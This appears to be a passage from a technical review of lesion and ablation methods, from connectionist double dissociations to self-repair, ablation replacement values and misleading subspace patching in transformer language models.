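Some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game when disabled. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a perfect double dissociation, and a researcher who trusted it might conclude that the first transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs a function that no longer works. Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would carry over to other games.

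The chip does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The lesions didn't reveal them because Jonas and Kording sorted the transistors by game, and a game uses many parts of the chip at once. The choice of tasks was therefore part of the problem, and they suggest that they could have learned more by making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation.

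In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading". He says brains have many circuits that can compensate for one another, which chips lack. This difference is real, but it doesn't make the inference from dissociation to modules valid, because Chater's fruit picker shows that backups can themselves create a dissociation. Sejnowski also objects that a chip can run any number of programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". This is a better reason for caution. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ mostly in their programs, which a lesion to the chip leaves intact. A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its connections, so a lesion can damage that knowledge directly, which makes neural networks a fairer test than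 the chip.

### Concrete and abstract words in one network

Many lesion studies take for granted what the psychologist Martha Farah named the "locality assumption" in 1994. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) describes it as the assumption that the mind consists of subsystems that interact so little that damage to one doesn't affect processing in the others. Farah argued against it with network models that produced double dissociations when damaged, even though their parts interacted throughout. Medler and colleagues accept this result, but note that the designers of her models, and of most others, had assumed or built in some specialisation of the parts.

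David Plaut drew a different lesson from such networks in his reply to Farah, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). He took them to challenge the idea that each function has a dedicated module. Different parts of a network may do different work even if none of them is dedicated to a single task.

Two patients showed a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words. PW could read 67% of concrete words, such as "tent", but only 13% of abstract ones, such as "fact". CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that he and Tim Shallice had built. It showed a similar pattern when damaged, although it had no separate component for either kind of word.

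The network learned to pronounce 40 words, half of them concrete and half abstract, by way of their meanings. It represented a meaning as a pattern over 98 units, each standing for a semantic feature such as having legs or involving change. The concrete words averaged about 18 features, and the abstract words fewer than five. Both kinds of word used the same two pathways. The direct pathway ran from the spelling through ten hidden units to the semantic units, and produced a first approximation of the meaning. In the second pathway, the semantic units exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, and this loop gradually pulled the approximation towards the exact meaning of a word the network had learned.

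The table gives the percentage of words the network still pronounced correctly, averaged over 50 random lesions of each kind.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from spelling to hidden units | 53% | 25% |
| 70% of those from semantic to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

Concrete words do better than abstract words when the direct pathway is damaged, but worse when the clean-up loop is severely damaged. Abstract words have too few features to engage the loop strongly, so they depend more on the direct pathway. Concrete words suffer less from damage to that pathway because the loop can often repair a poor first approximation. Severe damage to the loop removes this advantage, while the direct pathway alone can still process many abstract words correctly. Milder damage to the loop made little difference to which kind of word did better.

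Davies describes these results as complementary resource artefacts. Both tasks use the direct pathway and the loop as resources, but losing some of either resource hurts one task more than the other. A researcher who saw only the scores might posit separate modules for concrete and abstract words. That researcher would correctly infer that the lesions damaged parts with different functions, but would misidentify those functions.

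For this reason, Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), doesn't regard Plaut's network as a counterexample to his view that fully distributed networks don't ordinarily produce double dissociations. Plaut damaged two locations that contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the only remaining disagreement is whether to call those locations modules. Bullinaria suggests that dropping the word might reduce the confusion.

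### Opposite deficits from the same pathway

Bullinaria's reply works only if the opposite deficits come from different places. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, point out that although each of Plaut's lesion sites mainly produced one deficit, random damage to either site could produce both. They looked for the same result in a simpler network with less room for a division of labour. It had no hidden layer, and its 51 spelling units connected directly to 113 semantic units, which also connected to one another.

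Malharin and colleagues trained ten versions of the network on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, starting each from different random weights. They stopped training when the networks did equally well on both kinds of word, and made ten copies of each version to get 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random, and measured how far the resulting pattern of meaning was from the correct one.

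Cutting connections between spelling and meaning left most of the simulated patients worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the opposite pattern. Cutting connections among the semantic units produced only the concrete deficit. Damage to one set of connections can therefore produce opposite deficits, and even this very simple network had developed some division of labour.

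However, Malharin and colleagues called the result a double dissociation if they found even one patient with each deficit, and they counted any patient whose errors were larger on one kind of word. Some such differences are bound to occur by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000) base their argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* on this point. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and identified them as the two tails of a bell curve of performance.

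Suppose that a certain amount of damage hurts two tasks equally on average, and that the gap between the two scores follows a normal distribution. Among 1,000 damaged copies of the network, about 23 will do better on task I by more than two standard deviations, and about 23 will do better on task II by as much. If researchers write up only the most striking cases, they will publish those 46.

Testing the published cases again wouldn't expose the problem. Each gap could be perfectly repeatable, because the chance lies in which connections the lesion hit rather than in the measurement. Plaut had a similar concern about single-case studies, because lesions of the same size in his network had quite different effects. Unlike a neuropsychologist, who can't repeat an injury, someone studying a network can repeat a lesion many times at random and see whether a particular result is typical.

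### How many hidden units are enough?

Bullinaria also attributes many of the double dissociations in the literature to networks that were too small. He and Chater argued in 1995 that in a small network a single unit can act like a module, so removing it produces a dissociation in an arbitrary direction. They found that these effects disappeared in larger networks.

To see why, consider how much each hidden unit contributes to an output. Output unit i receives from hidden unit j the amount c_ij, which is j's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The output depends on the sum of these amounts, so the share that comes from unit j is

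C = c_ij / Σ_k c_ik

where k runs over all the hidden units. If C is much smaller than 1 for every unit, removing one of them hardly changes the output, and performance declines gradually as the damage grows.

C can be greater than 1 because some contributions are negative and cancel others. Suppose three hidden units contribute 5, −4 and 1. The total is 2, so the unit that contributes 5 has a ratio of 2.5. Removing it changes the total to −3, and the output unit switches from on to off. But if 100 hidden units contributed 0.02 each, the total would again be 2, and removing one of them would lower it only to 1.98.

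Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same task. Many contributions in the 30-unit network were much larger than the total they belonged to, but very few were in the 100-unit network. He concludes that avoiding these artefacts takes "tens, or even hundreds" of times the minimum number of hidden units needed to learn the task.

In the larger networks, Bullinaria found dissociations in one direction only. The task was to turn one string of ten binary digits into another. Most items followed a consistent rule, and a few irregular items had random answers. The regular items were easier to learn because weight changes that helped with one also helped with the others. By the end of training, the outputs for regular items were further from the threshold at which an answer counted as wrong, so it took more damage to push them across it. Removing units, removing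 connections, shrinking all the weights and adding random noise all tended to hurt the irregular items first.

This pattern depends on showing the network all the items equally often. An irregular item that appears often enough in training can become more resistant to damage than a rare regular one. In a network with 100 hidden units, Bullinaria made the irregular items about 30 times as frequent as the regular ones. Light damage then mostly destroyed regular items, and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. He obtained a crossover in a fully distributed network by comparing suitable amounts of damage to hidden units and to connections.

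This is consistent with the proof that a single resource can't produce a crossover, because removing hidden units and removing connections affect the two kinds of item at different rates and so don't reduce the same resource. But it means that size alone can't guarantee the inference. Bullinaria had to balance regularity against frequency carefully to get this result. He thinks it could also happen in real life, because irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of a language unless people use them often. English therefore already contains a similar balance.

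A network can also produce a double dissociation without being damaged. *State-trace analysis: dissociable processes in a connectionist network?* (2014) reports simulations with a simple recurrent network, which takes its own previous state as part of its input. Changing only its learning rate, which sets how much the weights change after each error, produced points that fell on more than one curve. Theorists generally count this network as a single system, though many psychologists would take such a plot as evidence of more than one process. A simpler network with one layer produced a single curve. The simulations illustrate Ashby and Bamber's point that state-trace analysis counts parameters rather than systems.

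### What the ablated units were tuned to

The researchers in these studies mostly compared scores with a network's overall design. Medler and colleagues also zero-ablated hidden units one at a time and compared the effects with what each unit had learned to respond to.

In one of their tasks, Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, to copy a string of eight binary digits but flip the last three if the first four were all zeros or all ones. They compared errors on the ordinary strings with errors on these exceptions. In an average network, removing any one of about five units increased errors more on the exceptions, and removing any one of about four others increased errors more on the ordinary strings. Removing any one of the remaining units either increased both kinds of error about equally or had no effect.

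In one network they analysed in detail, these effects matched what the units encoded. Ten units encoded single digits of the input, and removing them mainly hurt the ordinary strings. Three encoded the exceptional patterns, and removing them mainly hurt the exceptions. Three others had no interpretable role, and removing them did no substantial damage. A researcher with only the lesion data would therefore have inferred roughly what this network's units encoded.

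The match was worse in a network with nine hidden units that judged logical arguments. Some of the arguments contained "if … then", some "or", and some "not both … and". These are the errors after the removal of two of its units, H5 and H6:

| Unit removed | "If … then" | "Or" | "Not both … and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| H6 | 0 | 0 | 192 |

Medler and colleagues found that H6 responded specifically to "not both … and", but H5 was tuned to both that phrase and "if … then". Lesioning H5 had revealed only its tuning to "if … then", so the very clean double dissociation suggested that each unit handled one phrase. Medler and colleagues conclude that behavioural data alone would have given them the wrong account of the network's structure.

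The missing half has at least two possible explanations. Other units may have compensated for H5 on the "not both … and" problems, in which case the lesion results understate its role. Or H5's activity on those problems may not have affected the answer even in the intact network. In that case the lesion results reflect H5's contribution accurately, and its tuning is misleading, because recordings show what a unit responds to but not whether the network uses the response. The errors and the tuning are compatible with either explanation.

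Bullinaria's criticism also applies to these networks, since they have only nine or 16 hidden units. Medler and colleagues removed single units so that they could compare each deficit with one unit's role. Their results are good evidence about networks in which single units matter a great deal, but weaker evidence about other networks.

### A crossover among three features in two dimensions

The triangle of features a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2) and c = (−1/2, −√3/2) is small enough for us to calculate every effect of an ablation. We ablate a coordinate by setting it to zero before the network reads the features.

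If only b is active and we ablate coordinate 1, the vector becomes (0, √3/2). Its inner product with b's direction is 3/4, so b reads 0.75 instead of 1. If we ablate coordinate 2 instead, the vector becomes (−1/2, 0), and b reads 0.25. The same calculation for the other cases gives these readings after the ReLU:

| Coordinate ablated | a, when only a is active | b, when only b is active | c, when only b is active |
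|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the tasks are detecting a and detecting b, the two damaged networks show a crossover. Ablating coordinate 1 abolishes a and leaves most of b, while ablating coordinate 2 leaves a intact and removes most of b. But all three features use coordinate 1, and c uses coordinate 2 exactly as much as b does, so it would be a mistake to label coordinate 1 as the part for a and coordinate 2 as the part for b.

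The labels also depend on the triangle's orientation, which is arbitrary. The intact network's outputs depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so rotating the triangle doesn't change the outputs, and training can't favour one orientation over another here. If we rotate the triangle by 30 degrees, the vector for a becomes (√3/2, 1/2) and the vector for b becomes (−√3/2, 1/2). Ablating coordinate 1 then leaves both features at 0.25, and ablating coordinate 2 leaves both at 0.75, so the dissociation between a and b disappears.

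The last column of the table shows a different kind of error. Without coordinate 2, the network's reading is 0.25 for both b and c when only b is present. In the intact network, coordinate 1 adds 1/4 to the reading of c and coordinate 2 subtracts 3/4, for a total of −1/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. Ablating coordinate 2 leaves only the 1/4, exposing a false signal that coordinate 2 used to cancel. Someone who saw only the damaged network might think it had a connection whose purpose was to activate c in response to b.

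Coordinate 2 contributes −3/4 to a total of −1/2, so its value on Bullinaria's ratio is 1.5, well above the level at which he would expect removing a single unit to have erratic effects. This suggests that networks with superposition may resemble his small networks even if they have many units, because his criterion is how many units a network has relative to what its task needs, and a network in superposition has fewer dimensions than features. This is an extrapolation, since Bullinaria doesn't discuss superposition and none of these studies tested it.

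The resemblance also has limits. If a feature's direction is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate supplies a thousandth of its reading, so removing one does very little. Ablating a whole attention head or layer removes much more at once. Transformer components also read from a sum, so a researcher could calculate the same kind of ratio for each part before ablating it and be more suspicious of the result where the ratio is high.

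### The best explanation, not the only one

Davies thinks many of these criticisms attack an argument that neuropsychologists don't make, namely that a double dissociation logically guarantees separate modules. One counterexample would refute that argument, but no evidence in any science logically guarantees the theory that explains it. Reaction times don't either, and Davies observes that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". He asks only that data from patients be able to shift the balance of support between theories.

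On this view, simulations matter because they add rival explanations, and they matter more when the rivals are better. Suppose a theory with separate modules gives a particular crossover a probability of 0.5, and a theory without them gives it 0.05. Observing the crossover then multiplies the odds in favour of modules by ten. If simulations show that the probability without modules is really 0.25, the crossover still favours modules, but only doubles the odds. These numbers are invented, and in practice it is hard to say how often a realistic network without modules would produce a given result. Bullinaria's crossover, for example, required a careful balance between two factors, while Juola and Plunkett needed only to damage many networks and select from the results.

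Davies's main example is the debate about reading aloud. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and invented words, but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint". Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The traditional explanation is that readers have one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters to sounds by rule, and that each patient had lost a different one.

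In the late 1980s, Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland challenged this explanation with a single network trained on 2,897 words. It pronounced more than 97% of them correctly, with no separate routes for regular and irregular words. It was worse than adults at reading invented words, but a later network by Plaut and colleagues did about as well as adults. The claim that no single mechanism could read both irregular and invented words was therefore false, which made the double dissociation weaker evidence for separate routes.

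According to Bullinaria, damage to single-route networks could reproduce KT's problems but not WB's. To explain both disorders, Seidenberg, Plaut and their colleagues used a larger model with a second route that went through the meanings of words. The direct route from spelling to sound handles both irregular and invented words, while the route through meaning helps with irregular words but not invented ones. The two disorders therefore don't reveal a separate part for each task. The researchers also had to assume that people divide the work between the routes differently before injury, to explain why losing the route through meaning harms some patients' reading of irregular words more than others'.

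Both sides ended up with two routes but still disagreed about what each one does. Chater's conclusion allows for this kind of progress. He rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering modules, but accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. His example is WB's disorder.

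## What does an ablation show when the rest of the model compensates or breaks?

Researchers who treat the drop in performance after an ablation as the ablated part's contribution assume that the rest of the model works as it did before. Neuropsychologists make the same assumption, called subtractivity, about brain damage. The drop is too small if later components make up for the loss, and too large if the replacement value disrupts them. Both effects can occur in the same run and partly cancel.

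### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

An early example of compensation came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which John gives something to Mary. In the paper's account, the heads that detect the repeated "John" lead other heads to steer attention away from that name. Three "name mover" heads late in the model then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

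Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The difference between the logits of the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the answer. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Before the ablation, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured "John", and one apparently copied the subjects of clauses.

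But in the intact model, the name movers contribute more to the right answer than any other heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains it to work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. They compared two measures of how much an attention layer matters. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

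Across 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most layers and prompts. The total effect should be at least as large, since ablation also removes whatever later layers would have built on the missing output. To explain the shortfall, they measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

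The two kinds of response have different implications for the ablated layer. Let x be its contribution and f a later component's, so that the output is

y = x + f

Suppose a layer writes x, a later component writes f, and the output y is x + f. If f always equals −x, the later component cancels whatever the layer writes, and y is zero with or without the layer. If instead f is zero in normal runs but supplies the missing x when the layer is ablated, y stays equal to x. Ablating the layer has no effect on y in either case, but the intact model gets its output from the layer only in the second case.

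### How much of a lost effect returns

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. One study tested each head of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in other models. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head raised the right answer's logit. Because self-repair varies so much, we can't correct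 ablation scores by adding back a fixed percentage.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If nothing else responds,

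change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalisation restores more than half of the loss even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. They now suspect that much self-repair is a by-product of other mechanisms or of the ablation itself, though they first assumed that models did it intentionally.

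Erasure accounts for another part of the measured self-repair. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3x. The formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, even though no component has replaced the head's contribution. The ablation effect of 0.3x is the head's net contribution here, and the direct effect of x overstates it.

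Such cancellation is also common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. When they doubled a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output. They caution that complete removal puts the model in an unnatural state, and that this last effect may have other causes. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

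Rushing and Nanda suggest a different explanation for those heads, though they call it speculative. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the earliest one to do it may also signal that the task is done. If an ablation removes that head, a later head does the task instead. Consistent with this, the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text, and they start doing so in the original task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda also mention that the heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to show self-repair.

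### Redundant pairs and backups

Ablating one component at a time can't distinguish compensation from redundancy, where two components both supply the answer in every run although either would be enough. In the invented example below, the score M is the sum of the outputs of A and B, capped at 10.

| | Redundant pair | A with B as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A, intact model | 10 | 10 |
| Output of B, intact model | 10 | 0 |
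| Output of B after ablating A | 10 | 10 |
| M, intact model | 10 | 10 |
| M after ablating A | 10 | 10 |
| M after ablating B | 10 | 10 |
| M after ablating both | 0 | 0 |

In both systems, ablating A or B alone has no effect, so a researcher who relied on single ablations would discard both components. Ablating A and B together shows that the model needs at least one of them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude from cases like this that importance is not always a property of a single component. If removing A has a different effect when B is missing, the importance of each depends on the other.

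To tell which system we have, we have to record B's output before and after ablating A, because joint ablation reduces M to zero in both systems. B's output stays at 10 in the redundant pair and rises from 0 to 10 in the system with a backup. The difference matters for describing the mechanism, because a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model is not part of how that model produces the answer.

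Restoring components can also distinguish the two systems. We start with A and B both ablated, then give one of them back the output it has in the intact model. In the redundant pair, restoring either one brings M back to 10. In the system with a backup, restoring A brings M back to 10, but restoring B's normal output of 0 has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the redundant pair's pattern, in which patching any one component changes the answer but ablating any one does not, can occur with any number of components from two up.

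*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes such differences as an interaction between a component and the rest of the model. In the notation of this example,

corrupting effect = restoring effect + interaction

For A in the redundant pair, this gives 0 = 10 + (−10). The interaction is zero if the rest of the computation is linear, and it is small if the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Otherwise, one component's score includes an effect that also depends on other components.

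Joint ablation helps only if the researcher ablates the right set. Wang and colleagues removed three heads together and still saw almost no effect, because the backup heads were not among them. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, so nobody can test every combination in a large model. Removing more components also disturbs the model more. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that a head's measured effect may not hold when something else in the circuit changes. It recommends testing this directly by running the two interventions that single-site patching leaves out.

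### Single-feature ablations with no effect

The problem is severe in cross-layer transcoders, whose sparse features Ameisen and colleagues use in place of a model's MLPs. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, replaced the value of one feature at a time in transcoders for two small language models. Most replacements had no effect. Thousands of features were active, but on average only about 185 had a non-zero effect in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B.

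Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation. But many of the features may be irrelevant to the task. A hundred features chosen by gradient attribution reproduced the original model's predictions about as well as 4,000 active features chosen at random, so most active features can't be contributing much.

Ablating features one at a time missed some that help in combination. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, Chen and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked features in Llama-3.2-1B and measured how far its predictions diverged from the original model's. When they ranked features by attribution, keeping 200 instead of 50 reduced the divergence from 1.33 to 0.85. When they ranked them by the effect of replacing each one alone, the divergence fell only from 1.26 to 1.22.

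They also measured interactions between pairs of features:

synergy = recovery from both − recovery from one − recovery from the other

In the redundant pair above, the synergy would be 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. One feature in Llama responds to words that begin with "J", and another responds to "Jacob". Their synergy was −0.375, as we would expect if they carry overlapping information. Chen and colleagues point out that the "Jacob" feature might instead suppress the "J" feature's contribution. The "J" feature had a positive synergy of 0.156 with a feature for given names, so those two had a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

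### What to put in a component's place

To see how much the choice of replacement value matters, imagine a component that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half. A later layer squares this number, so the intact model outputs 1 or 9. The damage is the squared difference between the ablated and intact models' outputs, averaged over inputs.

| Method | Replacement value | Ablated model's output | Average damage |
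|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | (1 + 81)/2 = 41 |
| Resample ablation | 1 or 3, at random | 1 or 9 | (0 + 64)/2 = 32 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 4 | (9 + 25)/2 = 17 |
| Optimal ablation | √5, about 2.24 | 5 | (16 + 16)/2 = 16 |

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another randomly chosen input. Half the time this is the right value, and otherwise the model behaves as if it had received the other kind of input. Mean ablation avoids these extremes, but here the mean isn't quite the best constant because the later layer isn't linear. None of the four replacements contains any information about the current input, yet the damage ranges from 16 to 41.

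Li and Janson introduce optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

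Li and Janson use this to separate two effects of an ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing, as they call it, occurs when the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. The value may cause those layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with what other components carry and produce a combination that never occurred in training. In the example, zero ablation does 25 more units of damage than optimal ablation. Both delete the same information, so the extra damage must come from the choice of zero.

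They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences about John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So about two thirds of a typical component's mean-ablation score came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information. The choice of method also affected which components seemed important. Patching from a closely matched sentence should give later layers less misleading information, and its ranking of components correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

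Noise also made the important layers harder to tell from the others in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual sentence, either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with an optimal constant, and then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while no group recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

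Optimal ablation reduces disturbance, but it doesn't address compensation. Li and Janson measure how well the model could have done without a component. In the system with a backup, the model could have done perfectly without A, so A still scores zero even though it alone performs the task in the intact model.

### Activations outside the natural range

A replacement can produce an activation the model would never compute, even when each of its values occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also found that three common types of intervention move the activations of real language models away from their natural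 distribution.

Such a shift can produce the expected answer in the wrong way. In one of their examples, a small circuit reads an activation with four coordinates and assigns it to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The average difference between the natural activations of the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B activation should turn that activation into a class A one.

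| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First natural B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The class changes as expected, but only because of unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. Averages can mislead here too. The mean of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the units, so the circuit assigns it to class B.

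Grant and colleagues also argue that many unnatural shifts are harmless, because the next layer doesn't respond to them. In this circuit, adding any multiple of (2, 0, 5, −3) leaves all three units unchanged. That vector is about seven times as long as the shift that activated unit 3, so a shift's size is a poor guide to whether it does harm. A shift with no visible effect in one context can still change the output in another, and whether that matters depends on what the researcher is trying to show.

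In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations is any more informative in language models. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so Liu and Chen could check whether an intervention that gave the expected answer had depended on them. In a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying interventions that gave the expected answer through a hidden pathway. Those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

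Liu and Chen had more success with a different test, in which they repeated each intervention while forcing later neurons to stay within their natural ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This reliably exposed pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but not those that produced only unusual combinations of normal values. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a grammar task. Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that kind of intervention away from the directions that normally carry the answer.

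## When do patching and attribution credit a path the model does not use?

Activation patching usually replaces everything a component computes at one position. But a component can carry many features, so researchers also patch single directions in its activations, hoping to isolate the feature that matters. Such a patch can change the answer as expected even if the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs. Attribution can also mislead because its scores are based on how the output responds to tiny changes, and removing a component is a large change.

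### A path made of two unused parts

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher moves the base run's activation along v until it matches the source run in that direction:

patched activation = base + [(source − base) · v] v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that v can combine two unrelated parts. Suppose a component's activation is (−1, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run, and the rest of the model reads only the second coordinate. Coordinate 1 tracks the input but can't affect the output, so it is causally disconnected in their terms. Coordinate 2 could affect the output but stays at 0, which they call dormant. If v is (1, 1)/√2, the patch works like this:

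- The source minus the base is (2, 0).
- The inner product of (2, 0) with v is √2.
- Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
- Adding (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1).

Coordinate 2 is now 1, although it is 0 in both runs. Other patches between the same two runs give these results:

| Patched direction | Patched activation | Output (coordinate 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
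| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Patching either coordinate alone has no effect. The diagonal patch takes the difference in coordinate 1 and adds half of it to coordinate 2, creating a connection the model didn't have. If v makes an angle α with the first axis, coordinate 2 changes by 2 cos α sin α. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the direction with the strongest effect would favour an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant parts.

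### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the task of completing sentences about John and Mary. Some heads in GPT-2 small write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use it to attend to the other name. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but a patch that transfers the signal should make the name movers attend to "John".

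They found two directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that, when patched, changes the output in a chosen way. One was in the hidden activations of an MLP between the two groups of heads, and the other was in the residual stream just after that MLP. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

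| Patched part | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space is disconnected from the output. Patching along the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for the residual stream Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the name movers'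 attention doesn't depend on it. The MLP's output depended only weakly on the order of the names in ordinary runs, but strongly after the patch.

They found a similar pattern for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

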